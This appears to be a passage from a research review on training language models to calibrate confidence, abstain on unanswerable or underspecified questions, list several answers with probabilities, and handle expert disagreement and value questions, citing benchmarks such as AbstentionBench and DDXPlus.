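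A coherent model can also be overconfident. Dragonevskiy found almost no incoherence in a 7-billion-parameter model, but the model was nearly certain about most items. Giving 100% to one claim and 0% to its negation is as coherent as giving 50% to each. The factual errors also remained, and Dragonevskiy concludes that coherence is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient.

The way a question is asked also affects coherence. Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly coherent when they asked about all 14 possible events in a single prompt. Adding an irrelevant note, such as that the user had drunk coffee that morning, made it significantly less coherent. They suggest rewarding a model for coherence across a group of questions. This could teach it to consider related events before answering, which seems useful even when nobody will ever learn the answer.

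### Missing facts and false premises

Questions with missing information are the easiest of the five kinds to turn into training data, because a trainer who deletes a fact from a question knows exactly what is missing. The rubric can then include points for naming that fact, as in the earlier dosing example, if the grader can tell when a reply is specific.

Models trained mainly to solve problems seem to do poorly on such questions. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, which included questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises, subjective interpretations or outdated information. Training models to reason made their abstention 24% worse on average, even in maths and science, and larger models did little better than smaller ones. These models are now well over a year old, so the figures may not describe current ones,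 but the result is what we would expect from a reward based only on correctness.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models can internally recognize that a problem is unsolvable and still fail to say so. Where a model already recognizes this, training might only need to change what it writes, which should be easier than teaching it to recognize unsolvable problems from scratch.

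*Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to decline to guess on unanswerable questions, and then to ask a useful question or name the key missing information. This is more helpful than "I don't know" because the user learns what to supply.

*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) ranks several acceptable responses. For the train that leaves at 9:00 and travels 120 km, they would be, from best to worst:

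1. asking how fast the train goes
2. giving a conditional answer, such as 11:00 at 60 km/h
3. saying that the question can't be answered

The reward penalizes "11:00" without the condition, because it rests on an unsupported assumption.

The ranking won't suit every conversation. When a user has already refused to give more details, as the user with the headache does in HealthBench, a conditional answer is more helpful than another question. Asking is also a poor choice when the missing fact would hardly change the answer.

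A bigger limitation is that deleted facts tend to be easy to notice. A question about arrival time, for example, obviously needs a speed. But when a patient forgets to mention a herbal remedy, nothing in the question shows that it is missing, and the trainer has no record of the omission. A model could do very well on edited problems by learning to recognize incomplete textbook exercises, and still miss the omissions that matter most in practice.

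### Several answers at once

A single answer with a single probability can leave out much of what a model knows. A doctor who suspects appendicitis but can't rule out a kidney stone would want to mention both. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to list three different answers with a confidence for each. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier penalty, which is the squared difference between confidence and outcome. Averaging gives each answer's penalty a weight of one third, which is low enough that the reward doesn't favor deliberately wrong answers.

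One test used DDXPlus, a set of medical cases in which several diagnoses can count as correct. The table compares the method with an RLCR model, which Puri and colleagues sampled three times to get its set of answers.

| Measure on DDXPlus | One answer, sampled three times | Three answers together |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses per set | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy of the top answer | 55% | 43% |
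| ECE of the top answer | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Tokens used | 1,378 | 510 |

The list included more correct diagnoses in much less text, and its stated confidence was well calibrated. But its first answer was correct less often, which is a serious drawback for a user who reads only the first line.

The method did worse on HotpotQA questions with one or both of the necessary paragraphs removed. The model's three confidences tended to add up to 100%, even though the right answer was among the three only 27% of the time. A calibrated model would have left most of the probability for answers it hadn't listed. The ECE of its top answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the model trained to give one answer. Puri and colleagues think the model started with a strong tendency to make the numbers add up to 100% and that training didn't explore enough alternatives to overcome it.

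This failure matters especially for unresolvable questions, where the truth may be something nobody has thought of. A list of three theories about Shakespeare's travels can look like a thorough account of the uncertainty, but a reader also needs to know how likely it is that all three are wrong. A model can't learn to estimate that from this training when a question has no reference answer, because the training still depends on marking each listed answer right or wrong.

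### When experts disagree

Where no reference answer exists, a trainer could score the model against expert opinion. For example, the trainer could ask a randomly chosen specialist whether a patient should have surgery, then use the Brier score to compare the model's probability with the reply. The model gets the best expected score by stating the share of specialists who would recommend surgery, which is 70% if seven in ten would.

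The model would then be calibrated, but about the specialists' opinions. How likely surgery is to help is a different matter, as a few cases show:

| What ten specialists think | Share who recommend surgery | Average probability that it will help |
|---|---|---|
| All ten think it is 60% likely to help | 100% | 60% |
| Five are certain it will help, five are certain it won't | 50% | 50% |
| Seven think it is 90% likely to help, three think 10% | 70% | 66% |

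(The table assumes that a specialist recommends surgery if it is more likely than not to help.)

In the first row, the specialists all agree on what to do, but all are quite unsure of the outcome. A model trained to match their verdicts would state 100%, which a patient could easily mistake for certainty about the outcome. Asking the specialists for the probability of the outcome would avoid this mistake. But the average of their probabilities could still be wrong, because experts who learned from the same textbooks can share an error. Their agreement would then mislead the model in the same way as its own consistent wrong answers.

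People can also disagree because of how a case is worded, as HealthBench's physicians seem to have done when a message lacked context. A model trained to match that disagreement would learn to treat an unclear question as an unsettled medical issue, when it should ask for the missing detail.

Disagreement among experts is still worth reporting. A patient who knows that three in ten specialists would advise waiting may decide to get a second opinion. The model should present this disagreement as a fact about specialists and give its own estimate of the outcome separately. In many medical cases, researchers can later check that estimate against what happened to similar patients.

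### Questions about values

Value questions often depend on facts that a model can be right or wrong about. Whether a war was justified, for example, depends partly on what its leaders knew and whether they had rejected an offer of peace. A model can state how confident it is about these facts, with calibrated confidence, and then explain how the verdict changes with the weight a person gives to, say, national independence or civilian lives.

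Moral questions that remain after the facts are settled are harder to score. Some philosophers think these questions have true answers. On that view, "70% likely to have been justified" is a meaningful estimate, but nobody has an answer key to test it against. Others think there are no moral truths, in which case the 70% has nothing to match. Coherence checks don't help much on either view, because a fanatic who is certain of every moral claim can pass them all.

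A trainer can still reward a model for declining to take sides, and Kirichenko and colleagues include subjective questions among those that call for abstention. Declining to take sides is sensible when a user asks which novel is the best ever written, but it would be reflexive hedging if the user asked whether slavery was wrong. Someone has to decide which value questions deserve doubt, and a model trained on those decisions will learn to reproduce them, whether or not they are right.
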